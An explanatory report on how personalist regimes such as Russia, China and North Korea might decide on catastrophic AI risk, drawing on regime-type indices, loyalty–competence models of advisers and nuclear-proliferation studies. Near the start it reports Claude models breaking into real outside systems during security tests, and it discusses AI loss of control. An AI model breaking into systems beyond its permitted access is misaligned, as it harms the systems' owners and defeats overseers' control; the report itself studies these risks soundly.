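# Catastrophic AI risk decisions in regimes where one leader decides

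## What is a personalist regime, and which AI powers have one?

In a personalist regime, one leader controls policy and appointments, and no party, army or other body can reliably constrain that leader. Muammar Gaddafi's Libya and Idi Amin's Uganda are textbook cases. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, writing in Good Authority after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, wrote that personalist regimes had grown from 23 percent of all dictatorships in 1988 to 40 percent.

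Some of these regimes will have to make decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The gravest of those decisions concern catastrophic AI risk, the risk of very large, hard-to-reverse harm from AI. Such harm could come from a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It could come from misuse, in which someone uses a system that works as intended to build a pathogen or shut down a power grid. It could also come from military escalation, if commanders who rely on AI for early warning or targeting end up in a war that none of them chose. A single leader may not see all these dangers the same way. Terrorist misuse threatens the leader along with everyone else, while misuse by the leader's own security services may look like a benefit.

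In September 2026 the American developer Anthropic reported, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. A warning now looks like this report, a technical document from the company that built the system. One reader can take it as an early sign of lost control, and another as an account of a badly configured test.

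A leader warned of a catastrophic AI risk has to decide whether to heed the warning. The leader may then have to decide whether to pause, which means deliberately halting or limiting some class of AI until a stated condition is met. The leader also has to decide, on a continuing basis, what to do with safety advice, meaning assessments of danger from the state's own scientists, officials and companies. In a personalist regime, nobody can reliably reopen these decisions, as a legislature, court or rival faction can where power is divided. No personalist regime has yet faced a documented decision to halt frontier AI, so predictions about what its leader would do are inferred from other cases, mainly nuclear ones.

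### Personalist, party, military and royal rule

The political scientist Barbara Geddes introduced the category of personalist regime in a 1999 article on how authoritarian regimes break down. She defined it as rule by a leader whom neither a strong party nor a unified military constrains, and distinguished it from rule by a dominant party and rule by the military as an institution. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, extended the scheme to 280 authoritarian regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They classified each regime by who controlled policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus: a ruling party in a dominant-party regime, the officer corps in a military regime, a royal family in a monarchy, and a narrow group around one individual in a personalist regime. They also allowed hybrids.

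A leader's uniform or ruling party is a poor guide to regime type. Geddes and colleagues count a general whom other officers cannot restrain as a personalist leader, whereas a rival data set labels a regime military if its leader has ever worn a uniform. Frantz and Ezrow (2011) point out in *The Politics of Dictatorship* that leaders often create or adopt a party to stay in power and then keep it too weak to act on its own, citing Rafael Trujillo's alliance with the Dominican Party.

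Frantz and Ezrow look instead at the people whose support the leader needs. In a party regime these are usually members of the politburo or central committee who have risen through the party. In a military regime they are the junta. In a personalist regime the leader picks them one by one. People who share an organisation can bargain with the leader together, while people who owe their posts to the leader tend to compete for favour. A personalist leader's inner circle, the few people with regular access to the leader, has no independent standing and so has little means of saying no.

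Personalism is also different from harshness. Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, finds that it varies independently of the usual measures of how democratic or autocratic a state is. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, describe the post-Stalin Soviet Union as a hard autocracy with working institutions, and Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan as a softer one with highly concentrated power. Elected governments can also become more personalist.

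### How researchers measure it

The four-way sorting gives each regime one label for its whole life. Milan Svolik, another scholar of authoritarian rule, objected that the categories overlap and that a fixed label cannot show when a party regime has become personalist. Researchers therefore also measure the degree of personalism in each year. *Personalism in Dictatorships*, by Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, lists the eight questions behind the most common index, which Geddes, Wright and Frantz published in 2018. Four of the questions cover the party and civilian office, and the other four cover the armed and security forces.

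Song and Wright applied a slightly longer version of the list to Kim Il-sung, North Korea's first leader, in *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective* (2018). The same year, Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright considered several of the questions for Xi Jinping in Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman*.

| Question | Kim Il-sung | Xi Jinping, as of 2018 |
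|---|---|---|
| Does high office depend on personal loyalty to the leader? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the leader create a new support party after taking power? | No | No |
| Does the leader control appointments to the party's executive committee? | Yes | Largely |
| Is that committee absent, or a rubber stamp? | Yes, by 1968 | Left open |
| Does the leader personally control the security apparatus? | Yes, from 1956 | Largely, through appointments |
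| Does the leader promote loyal officers or force others to retire? | Yes, from the start | Left open |
| Has the leader created a paramilitary force or guard of his own? | No | No |
| Has the leader imprisoned or killed officers without a fair trial? | Yes, from 1950 | Left open |

The researchers do not simply add up the yeses. They use a statistical model of the kind that examiners use for tests whose questions differ in difficulty. Each leader in each year has a hidden level of personalism, θ. Each question has a threshold, b, which is the level at which a yes becomes as likely as a no, and a sharpness, a, which sets how fast the odds change around that threshold:

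P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a is 2, a leader one unit above the threshold has an 88 percent chance of a yes, and a leader one unit below it has a 12 percent chance. The researchers estimate the most plausible θ from the actual answers and publish it on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more personalist regimes. Questions with a larger a count for more, so two leaders with the same number of yeses can get different scores. Song and Wright combined their ten questions by another method and found four that tracked the overall score most closely: whether high office depends on loyalty, whether the leader controls the party's executive committee, whether that committee is a rubber stamp, and whether the leader personally controls the security apparatus. Those four are the natural questions to ask first about a regime that nobody has scored.

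The index is weakest where inner politics are secret. Outsiders can see a purge or a new guard unit, but rarely whether a politburo talked its leader out of something, and to them a committee that agrees with the leader looks much like one that is afraid to object. Geddes and colleagues ask their coders only for facts, such as how a regime fell, but acknowledge that they themselves have to judge what some events mean in context. In Song and Wright's coding, a yes normally stands for the rest of the leader's time in office, so the score reflects a leader's gains in power well but is slow to reflect losses.

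Research teams also disagree a good deal about personalism. Blattman and colleagues compared six measures of it and found correlations between 0.12 and 0.46, most around 0.2. Eight measures of autocracy agreed far better, at 0.73 to 0.92. Some of the gap is because three of the six personalism measures were not designed specifically for authoritarian regimes, but even the fixed label and the yearly index from Geddes's own team correlate at only 0.43. Mao Zedong's rule counts as personalist on some measures and institutionalised on others. I would not expect closer agreement on any living leader.

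### Where North Korea, Russia and China stand

The index ends in 2010, before Kim Jong Un and Xi Jinping took power, so rating today's leaders means applying its method to years its data does not cover.

North Korea is the easiest country to classify as personalist. Song and Wright trace how Kim Il-sung first subdued the army and the security organs, and then the party, which by 1968 had little power to constrain his appointments or policies. The country's personalism score stayed far above the average for authoritarian regimes for the rest of his life. His son succeeded him in 1994, followed by his grandson. Song and Wright find no other modern dictatorship, apart from monarchies, with three generations of family rule.

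Russia is also high on the scale. Frantz and Wright treat Vladimir Putin as a clear personalist leader who came to dominate through a weak party built to support him. In the 2018 article, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright note that he was running for president as an independent, that his support rested on money distributed through personal relationships, and that he had his own security force, the National Guard. Blattman and colleagues add that Russia's post-communist autocracy has never been as institutionalised as China's.

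Scholars disagree about whether China is a personalist regime. It began as a party regime, and Song and Wright's index of personalism climbs steeply as Mao takes control of the party in the Cultural Revolution, then drops after his death in 1976. Collective leadership followed. When the party abolished presidential term limits in 2018, Shirk wrote in *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018), "Personalistic rule is back." Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright judged that year that Xi had moved closer to personalist rule without crossing the threshold, because he had risen through a well-organised party that still promoted officials partly for competence, and because he had no armed force loyal to him alone.

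Much of the evidence for that caution has since weakened. In *Changes of Factional Dynamics under Xi Jinping* (2026), Wu sorts the members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body of about 25 people, by allegiance. Wu finds no member in 2012 who was clearly Xi's protégé. By 2017 at least twelve were Xi's people, and after 2022 almost no leaders remained who had their own networks and no close tie to Xi. Wu concludes that China has moved from rule by a small group to rule by one man. Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*, which draws on the Oslo political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen, also lists China beside Russia and North Korea.

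Xi's purges are harder to interpret. By April 2026, Wu reports, the party had punished or begun investigating 47 members and alternates of the Central Committee elected in 2022, or 12.5 percent, compared with 5.32 and 0.8 percent at the same stage of the two previous committees. Five of the seven members of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had also been purged. Wu doubts that this shows serious resistance to Xi, because many of the victims were his own followers. Under collective leadership, a faction's chief would shield an accused protégé. Now all the factions are subordinate to Xi, they inform on one another, and he decides who is purged.

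Xi's treatment of the army supports Wu, at least on personnel. Saunders explains in *PLA Watch #17* that many analysts assume a tacit bargain in which the party leaves the military some autonomy in return for political loyalty. In January 2026 Xi purged Zhang Youxia, a vice-chair of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. If the bargain still exists, it gives the generals little protection.

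The party's formal institutions still operate. According to the *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), 162 members and 117 alternates met in Beijing in late October. Wu's percentages imply an original committee of about 376, so roughly a quarter of the seats were empty, though deaths and illness may explain some of the absences. *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) reports that the meeting confirmed 33 expulsions and set the next party congress for the second half of 2027, when observers expect Xi to seek a fourth term. A committee that meets and votes on schedule is consistent with either reading. A case in which a party body stopped a decision Xi wanted would be better evidence, but secrecy would hide such a case.

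From what outsiders can observe, China's government began as a party regime, and its degree of personalism is high and rising. Xi's control over appointments is well documented, but his control over every major policy is more of an inference. China differs from Russia mainly below the top leadership, where it still has a disciplined organisation that can gather expertise and carry out orders.

For frontier AI, China matters most of the three. Chinese companies build the best openly released models, which are some months behind the strongest American systems, so a pause that excluded China would let one of the two leading AI powers keep building. Russia has no comparable developer, but it has a vast nuclear arsenal and strong military reasons to put AI into weapons and command systems. An agreement to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions would be much less useful without Putin's consent.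 Both states have official bodies that deal with AI, but neither Xi nor Putin has to take their advice.

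## Why might a leader who decides alone hear poor advice?

An able adviser can be a threat to a leader who decides alone. Someone who understands the state well enough to spot a danger to the leader can also tell when a rival is about to win, and may prefer to join the winning side. A less able adviser is safer to appoint but gives worse advice, a problem known as the loyalty–competence trade-off.

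The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled the trade-off between loyalty and competence in a 2011 paper, *Dictators and Their Viziers*. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls theirs the first model of the trade-off. It covers a single encounter between a dictator, a minister and an enemy who might win the minister over. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called it a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. Others have since built their own versions. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models a subordinate who considers prospects outside the leader's service when deciding how loyal to be.

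### How fear of losing power lowers the quality of advice

In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) follow leaders over many rounds instead of one. The paper is forthcoming in the American Journal of Political Science, according to Egorov's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026).

In each round, there is a probability q that the leader is vulnerable, meaning that a challenger will win unless the leader takes precautions. The leader cannot see this directly but can consult an adviser before choosing a policy. A safe policy guarantees survival but reduces the leader's payoff by C. A risky policy avoids that reduction, but a vulnerable leader who chooses it loses power. The adviser's competence, θ, is the probability of reading the situation correctly. It ranges from 1/2, which is no better than a coin toss, to 1, and the leader may appoint anyone in that range.

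An adviser who sees no danger has no reason to lie, but one who sees danger might. If the adviser reports it, the leader takes the safe policy, survives and pays a wage, w. If the adviser says that all is well, the leader takes the risky policy. When the danger is real, the leader falls and the new ruler gives the adviser a reward, R. When the adviser has misread the situation, the leader survives, finds out about the lie and imposes a punishment, π. The size of R depends on how close the adviser is to the opposition, which the leader cannot observe. The adviser lies if R is larger than a threshold:

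R* = w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)

The fraction at the end is the odds that the adviser has misread the situation and the leader is safe. For a very able adviser these odds are close to zero, so a reward slightly above the wage is enough to make betrayal worthwhile. A mediocre adviser who sees danger may well be wrong and risk punishment for nothing, and this uncertainty keeps the adviser loyal.

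An example with invented numbers, not Egorov and Sonin's, shows why a leader might choose the weaker adviser. Suppose the leader is vulnerable 10 percent of the time, the punishment is nine times the wage, and the opposition's rewards average ten times the wage, with small rewards more common than large ones.

| | Adviser with θ = 0.9 | Adviser with θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward needed to buy a lie | 11 times the wage | 23.5 times the wage |
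| Chance of a lie when the adviser sees danger | 33% | 10% |
| Chance that the leader falls in a given round | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Chance that the leader pays for the safe policy | 12% | 24% |

The leader can fall because the adviser lies or because an honest adviser misses the danger. The weaker adviser misses more but lies so much less that the leader is safer overall. However, the leader also adopts the safe policy twice as often, mostly because of false alarms. With these numbers, the weaker adviser is the better choice only if losing power is more than about nine times as bad as adopting the safe policy. Egorov and Sonin prove more generally that the more a leader stands to lose by falling from power, the less competent an adviser the leader appoints.

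Repression raises the stakes of losing power. After each power struggle in the model, the winner decides whether to execute the loser. Execution may delay the next challenger by a round, but it also gives the winner a lasting reputation. If that leader later loses, the next winner has good reason to fear a comeback by someone who executes rivals, and so executes the fallen leader too. For leaders without such a record, losing power can be temporary. Of the 54 leaders of Mexico that Egorov and Sonin count in the nineteenth century, 17 held the post more than once. A leader who has executed rivals can expect no second chance, and so chooses less competent advisers (a lower θ). The advisers' competence falls further as repression becomes more effective at keeping challengers away.

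The pattern can also sustain itself. In Egorov and Sonin's model, leaders who expect their successors to execute them whatever they do have no reason to refrain from repression, so an outcome in which every winner represses is always possible. Egorov and Sonin call such a regime a degenerate autocracy. Milder outcomes, in which rivals spare one another and appoint abler people, are possible only under some conditions.

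Egorov and Sonin offer this as a complement to the more familiar argument that personalist regimes make bad decisions because nobody can block them. In the same regime, the leader's inner circle may lack the knowledge to see a mistake coming, while anyone outside it who does see the mistake lacks the power to stop it. But fear of losing power is distinct from personalism, so two leaders with the same personalism score could have quite different advisers. About two decades into his rule over Spain, Francisco Franco brought in technocrats whose reforms of 1957–59 laid the basis for rapid growth. Egorov and Sonin treat this as consistent with their theory, because Franco had by then cut repression drastically.

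The model alone does not explain a disastrous war. In it, an insecure leader accepts a less competent adviser because this makes the leader less likely to fall, and the added mistakes are needless precautions. An unprovoked invasion is the opposite kind of mistake. Egorov and Sonin argue that incompetent advisers hired for their loyalty also give bad advice on matters where the leader's survival is not directly at stake. In their historical cases, they write, nobody betrayed the leader, but the inner circle failed to warn of the likely consequences. The argument is plausible, but it is not part of the model, whose equations cover only the choice between the safe and the risky policy.

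### What a warning is worth

That wider argument could apply to catastrophic AI risk. Egorov and Sonin do not discuss this risk, so the following example is also invented. Suppose a state is about to deploy a new AI system, and one in ten such systems is dangerous. An adviser studies the system and either warns the leader or gives the all-clear.

If 100 of 1,000 such systems are dangerous, an adviser with a θ of 0.9 warns about 90 of the dangerous ones and, wrongly, about 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Half of the warnings are right, so a warning raises the probability of danger from 10 to 50 percent. The adviser clears the other 820 systems, of which 10 are dangerous, so an all-clear lowers the probability to 1.2 percent.

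A mediocre adviser, with a θ of 0.6, warns about 60 dangerous systems and 360 harmless ones. A warning from this adviser raises the probability of danger only to 14.3 percent, and an all-clear lowers it only to 6.9 percent. A leader who would pause deployment if the probability of danger passed 25 percent would act on the able adviser's warning but not on this one's, even when the mediocre adviser is right.

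Poor advice makes a leader overconfident only when the leader overrates the adviser. A leader who knows that the adviser is mediocre learns little from an all-clear and stays about as worried as before. But if the leader believes θ is 0.9 when it is really 0.6, an all-clear seems to put the danger at 1.2 percent when it is really 6.9 percent, almost six times as high. The same leader would also take warnings too seriously, reading a 14.3 percent danger as an even chance, which is an error of similar size.

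### Who advised Putin before the invasion of Ukraine?

Egorov and Sonin attribute Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine to botched handling of intelligence and decision-making at the top of the state. Many analysts had thought Putin was bluffing because a war would do both sides so much harm. Over a quarter of a century, Egorov and Sonin write, Putin came to rely on old personal connections more than on professional officials. He gave high posts to low-ranking security officers and as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Before the invasion, he ignored public and private advice from military and foreign-policy experts unless it fully supported his decision. In *How Autocracies Unravel*, an article in his business school's Kellogg Insight, Egorov says the decision came down to "just a few people close to Putin who acted like yes-men."

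The promotion of bodyguards fits the model well, since a leader who fears betrayal promotes people he already trusts. The ignored experts fit it less well. In the model, the leader always follows his adviser, since otherwise he would have no reason to appoint one. But Egorov and Sonin report that people in Russia who could judge the risk did speak up and made no difference. Appointing abler people would not have helped a leader who accepted only agreement. The promotions are also weak evidence of what anyone told Putin about Ukraine in the winter before the invasion, and Egorov and Sonin describe the evidence on that decision as anecdotal.

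The invasion is not an independent test of the 2026 model either, because the first version of Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023) came out a year after it. The basic trade-off has stronger independent support. The two economists had published it eleven years before the war, and they list five empirical studies that find it in other settings, including Mao's Cultural Revolution. Their other historical cases include Nicholas II's entry into the First World War, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and the Argentine junta's seizure of the Falkland Islands, all of which ended badly. They concede that people could have justified each of these decisions at the time. A proper test would also need to include gambles by badly advised leaders that succeeded, and good decisions by leaders whose advisers were just as loyal.

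Even Sonin does not think that the quality of advice explains the war by itself. His *Modern Imperialism and the Origins of the Russia-Ukraine War* (2024) argues that no single model can account for it, and that Putin would not have invaded without both the Russian imperial tradition and the state's decay into a corrupt, personalist regime. In Russia.Post's *'Walking a Fine Line'* (2026), an interview about his book on the invasion, the sociologist Konstantin Gaaze sets aside the imperial mindset and Putin's personal qualities, and traces the war to specific decisions, coalitions and disappointed expectations. If Gaaze is right, a better-informed inner circle might still have wanted the war.

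Democracies make bad forecasts too. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it dramatically underestimated what would follow. They add that the war did not threaten stability at home, unlike Putin's, Hussein's and the junta's wars.

### Do loyal circles miss the dangers of new technology?

The political scientist Rose McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, extends the argument to emerging technologies, with nuclear weapons and AI in mind. She expects personalist leaders to handle these technologies badly because they surround themselves with loyalists instead of competent technocrats. People who understand the risks of a new technology may be absent from such a regime, or may lack decisive influence when they bring the leader unwelcome news.

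Much of her explanation is about how the leader thinks. Psychologists distinguish quick, intuitive judgement from slow, deliberate analysis. A leader who has to win over a coalition must at some point give reasons, which forces some deliberate analysis, while a personalist leader can act on intuition alone. Personalist leaders have also usually taken great risks to gain power and succeeded, so they have learned to trust their instincts. Their advisers, who may fear for their jobs or their lives, rarely contradict them.

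Overconfidence, which McDermott defines as being more confident than accurate, is common where feedback is slow or rare. Weather forecasters predict rain well because they forecast it often and soon learn whether they were right. They do worse on tornadoes and hurricanes, which are rarer. Leaders have even fewer results to learn from in nuclear crises or with untested military technology. Loss of control over an AI system would be harder still, because a leader might get no practice before the one judgement that mattered.

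In Egorov and Sonin's model the leader punishes only lies, whereas advisers in McDermott's account keep quiet because telling the truth is dangerous to them. Such advisers may know that a system is unsafe, so testing their competence would not reveal that they are holding back. A leader who mistakes their silence for expert reassurance treats a weak all-clear as a strong one, as in the worked example.

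It is less clear how much of this is specific to personalist regimes. In one of McDermott's examples, defence contractors and people in the armed forces remained overconfident about the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, until crashes had killed more than sixty people. She also draws on simulated war games in which overconfident players, who were not dictators, were more likely to attack. The biases are general, but she gives a reason to expect fewer corrections when one person decides. That expectation is reasonable, though it rests on an account of how loyal circles usually behave, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of technology decisions across regimes would be.

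### Can AI itself mislead a leader?

In the Foreign Affairs essay *Spirals of Delusion*, political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that a leader who turns to AI for better information may get worse information. Every government adjusts its actions after seeing the results. In democracies, voters, journalists and opposition parties provide corrections, though imperfectly. Authoritarian governments have fewer sources of correction, and machine learning looks like an easy substitute because it seems to show rulers what people think without letting them say it openly.

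An AI system can give a leader who decides alone poor advice because its data is distorted. Officials whose careers depend on a figure tend to make it look better than it is, and frightened citizens write only what is safe. The leader's beliefs then shape what the system looks for and how officials interpret its output. For example, if the police train a system on past arrests to find likely dissidents, it directs them to groups they already suspect. They make more arrests in those groups, which seems to confirm that the system was right, and the leader receives statistics that reflect his own prejudices.

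Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and points to a test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego. Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect sensitive content. The model had large blind spots because people who expect censorship avoid the phrases it needs to learn. Training it on more Weibo posts barely helped, but training it on uncensored posts by Chinese-language Twitter users improved it a good deal. Farrell infers that authoritarian governments depend more than they admit on information produced in freer societies.

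Surveillance AI can also mislead a leader when real threats are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, consider a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches most of the ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. Local officials may then hide alerts to look competent or inflate them to look vigilant. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that AI masks the ruler's lack of knowledge without curing it, because it makes doubtful data look precise.

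All three works are mainly about watching people, who behave differently when they know the state is watching. A leader's AI tools should do better on technical hazards than on public opinion, because viruses and reactors do not react to being watched. The weak point for technical hazards is the officials who supply the reports. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting diseases. Farrell and colleagues recount that when a new virus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities did not use the system, punished the doctor who first reported a SARS-like illness, and kept announcing that there were no new cases until important local political meetings had ended. Software in Beijing could not have analysed reports that Wuhan had not sent. However, local officials can hide bad news under any kind of central government, so the episode is better evidence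 about the effects of hierarchy and fear than about the effects of rule by one person.

### How leaders try to learn the truth, and where the model stops

Leaders know that people lie to them, and many take steps against it. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials can see and let citizens complain through petition systems. Farrell and colleagues mention speculation in a 2013 study that China removed online complaints more slowly than one might expect because the leadership found them useful. When people are allowed to criticise a mayor, the central government can learn a good deal about the mayor at little risk to the leader.

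These channels mostly carry grievances, though. A secret poll can show that people are angry about pollution or a failed bank, but not that a classified AI project is unsafe, because the respondents have never heard of it. Only a few engineers and officials would know, and in a personalist regime their posts depend on the leader. Freer media would uncover more, but Egorov and Sonin point out that relying on anyone's private information, whether a minister's or an editor's, means sharing power with that person. Leaders with the most to fear would be the least willing to share power.

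A leader can also consult a council. Egorov and Sonin extend their model to this case and find that council members pool what they know, and that an adviser tempted to lie cannot count on the others to lie as well. A leader can therefore choose more competent people for a council than as a sole adviser, though higher stakes still lead the leader to choose less competent ones.

In the worked example, five advisers with a θ of only 0.6 who all warn independently would raise the probability of danger from 10 to about 46 percent, almost as much as one adviser with a θ of 0.9 would. But if four of them repeat what the fifth, the leader's favourite, says, the five warnings provide no more evidence than one.

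A leader can instead hire the ablest person and take away the means of betrayal. In a model by McMahon and Slantchev, which Egorov and Sonin cite, the ruler appoints the most competent general but keeps the army short of money. By analogy, a leader could tolerate brilliant scientists as long as they commanded no troops and had no independent funds. Soviet nuclear scientists, who had no army, warned their leaders about the weapons they were building.

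The model's main limit is that it concerns threats to the leader's rule. In it, an adviser lies about danger because a new ruler would reward the lie. A scientist who hides a flaw in a reactor or an AI system usually has no one to reward the lie, and would suffer from the accident along with everyone else. For purely technical hazards, the temptation to betray mostly disappears, and so does the leader's reason to avoid able people. The general incompetence of a circle chosen for loyalty may remain, as may the flattery that McDermott describes. Applying the theory to catastrophic AI risk is therefore an inference, and a weaker one than applying it to coups or wars.

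AI may be less separate from politics than reactors are. The engineers who run a state's AI for surveillance, censorship or military command have control of tools that a rival would badly want, so a leader could come to see them much as insecure leaders see generals. The leader would then have the same reason as in the model to prefer less able people, and acting on it would leave fewer of the staff who are best placed to notice that a system is getting out of control.

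## What do comparative studies show about personalist leaders and dangerous choices?

Theories about loyal advisers are hard to test directly because nobody publishes what advisers tell a leader. Researchers have instead compared personalist regimes with other governments on attempts to build nuclear weapons, military disputes and economic growth. Of these, seeking a nuclear weapon is most like a decision about AI, because the leader takes up a technology that could cause a catastrophe, usually despite foreign pressure and at great expense.

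### Who tries to build a nuclear weapon?

Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, argued that earlier studies found little link between a country's form of government and whether it sought nuclear weapons because they compared democracies with all other states. That comparison grouped Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein with leaders who had less freedom, such as a general who answers to a junta or a party chief whom the politburo can remove.

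They argue that personalist leaders have more to gain from a nuclear weapon. An army strong enough to deter a foreign invasion is also strong enough to overthrow the leader. Saddam Hussein feared a coup so much that he limited communication between senior officers, and his commanders could hardly plan or train together. A nuclear programme adds military power with less of this risk, because the scientists who build the weapon command no troops. Personalist leaders also have less to lose. North Korea kept spending on its programme while large numbers of its people starved. A leader under sanctions can also blame the hardship on foreign enemies.

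To test this, Way and Weeks looked at countries year by year from 1946 to 2009, removing each country once it had a nuclear weapon. They used eight yes-or-no questions, much like those of the later yearly index, to decide which regimes were personalist. They compared these regimes with all other governments, democratic or authoritarian. Because scholars disagree about when some nuclear weapons programmes began and ended, they ran their main tests on two lists of dates.

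Way and Weeks used two lists of the years in which countries pursued nuclear weapons. On one list, personalist regimes were pursuing them in 7 percent of their years, against 2.1 percent for all other governments. On the other, the figures were 5.4 and 2.7 percent. After adjusting for differences that might explain the gap, such as a country's wealth, military resources and number of neighbours, they found that the odds of a personalist regime pursuing nuclear weapons were about five times those of other governments on one list and six times on the other. The gap remained when they dropped North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

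Counting years has a drawback, which they acknowledge. A slow programme adds to the count for as long as it drags on, so an inept regime looks keener than an efficient one. Libya's programme ran from 1970 to 2003 on one list, while the other list leaves it out altogether. Way and Weeks therefore also tested when countries start, using a standard model of waiting times:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h(t) is the risk that a country that has not yet started a programme does so in year t, and h₀(t) is the same risk for an otherwise similar country without a personalist regime. The variable x is 1 for a personalist regime and 0 for any other, so the risk under a personalist regime is e^β times as high. Their basic estimate of e^β was 2.49.

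That figure is a better guide to leaders' decisions than the fivefold odds, but it comes from only 17 programme starts on one list and 15 on the other. If regime type made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance 2 to 9 percent of the time, depending on the version of the model. *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) kept the conclusion when it appeared in the American Journal of Political Science. But even on the list that shows more pursuit, personalist regimes were not seeking a weapon in 93 percent of their years.

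### Why do so many of these programmes fail?

A leader can start a nuclear programme with one decision, but finishing it takes many competent people working for years. Way and Weeks report that the political scientists Jacques Hymans and Alex Montgomery have studied why neo-patrimonial states may take so long to do so. In such states, formal institutions are weak and officials hold their posts through personal ties to the ruler. Some of these states pursue a weapon for decades and never get it.

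The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reconstructed the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes from documents and interviews with scientists and former officials. Her account in Good Authority, *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), found that neither Hussein nor Gaddafi watched his scientists closely, contrary to the usual picture of a dictator who meddles in everything. Some Libyan staff skipped work because of the commute and others took second jobs because their pay was so low, which left laboratories empty when the programme should have been expanding. Iraqi scientists stuck to their preferred technologies even when these produced no results. The programme's heads hid major failures and delays from Hussein. He realised that they were not telling him everything, but he had no institution that could audit them.

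Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi both weakened the state to protect themselves. Hussein fragmented Iraq's government, while Gaddafi dismantled Libya's institutions, which did more damage. Neither had a realistic idea of how long a nuclear weapon would take to build. Wars and domestic troubles also distracted both leaders from the programmes. Iraq was close to a major breakthrough in 1990, when Hussein invaded Kuwait, apparently because of Iraq's economic problems. The war that followed stopped the programme. Libya never came close to a weapon, and Gaddafi gave up his programme in 2003.

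Two failed programmes, with no successful ones for comparison, are not enough to establish how often personalist regimes fail compared with others. Iraq's programme also failed partly because of war.

Still, Braut-Hegghammer's cases illustrate a paradox she takes from other research, that personalist leaders are more likely to seek nuclear weapons but less likely to succeed. Whether they are more likely overall to get a bomb depends on the size of both effects. If a personalist regime is 2.5 times as likely as other governments to start a weapons program, it is more likely to end up with a bomb as long as its chance of finishing is more than 40 percent of theirs (1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4).

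Some personalist regimes have built nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks classify Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China as personalist, and both succeeded, as North Korea did later. They point out that Stalin's state was personalist but not neo-patrimonial, because one man dominated it but it had a highly developed bureaucracy. Hollowed-out state institutions therefore seem to explain Iraq's and Libya's failures to build the bomb better than one-man rule does. In this respect, today's China is more like Stalin's Soviet Union than Gaddafi's Libya.

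### Who starts military disputes?

Jessica Weeks, who co-wrote the nuclear study, examined the use of force in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012). She expected a regime's use of force to depend on who could punish the leader for a bad foreign-policy decision, and on how those people regarded force. Insiders in a civilian party regime can hold the leader to account and tend to be sceptical of military action. Officers in a junta can too, but they are readier to fight. In a personalist regime, there is no predictable way to restrain or remove a belligerent leader, and the people who reach the top tend to favour force.

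Her results broadly matched these expectations. Personalist regimes started more disputes on average than other types, while civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more belligerent than democracies. If Wu is right that almost everyone at the top of China's party now depends on Xi, China has been moving from a civilian regime with powerful insiders towards a personalist one.

Weeks counted a threat of force by one state against another as a dispute, though, even if nobody fired a shot, so the findings describe a readiness to take military risks more than a tendency to start major wars. *Credible Autocracies* (Perry, 2021) also found little agreement among scholars on which structural features make some autocracies more peaceful than others.

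*When personalism matters* (2024), an article in *Cooperation and Conflict*, examines nuclear latency and conflict. A latent state can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the hardest step towards a bomb, but has no bomb. According to the article, leaders of latent states feel safer from retaliation, and a leader whom nobody restrains is the most likely to act on that feeling.

The data cover pairs of countries from 1945 to 2000, with a separate entry for each direction, so an attack by Iraq on Kuwait is distinct from one by Kuwait on Iraq. For an average pair in a given year, latency raises the predicted chance that a country will start a dispute from 0.015 to 0.021 percent, a 40 percent increase on a tiny base. For a country with 150 possible targets, the chance of starting at least one dispute in a year would rise from about 2.2 percent to about 3.1 percent. Personalist regimes were also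 more likely to be latent, with a predicted chance of 9.9 percent against 5.3 percent for other regimes.

The evidence is thinner for the article's main claim, that latency makes personalist regimes in particular more aggressive. The effect of latency is distinguishable from zero only for regimes that score above about 0.66 on a personalism scale from 0 to 1, and only by a lenient standard that chance alone would meet one time in ten. In one alternative version of the test, the result narrowly misses even that standard. Most regimes score close to 0 or 1, so the data contain little information about regimes in between, or about what happens as a party regime gradually becomes more personalist.

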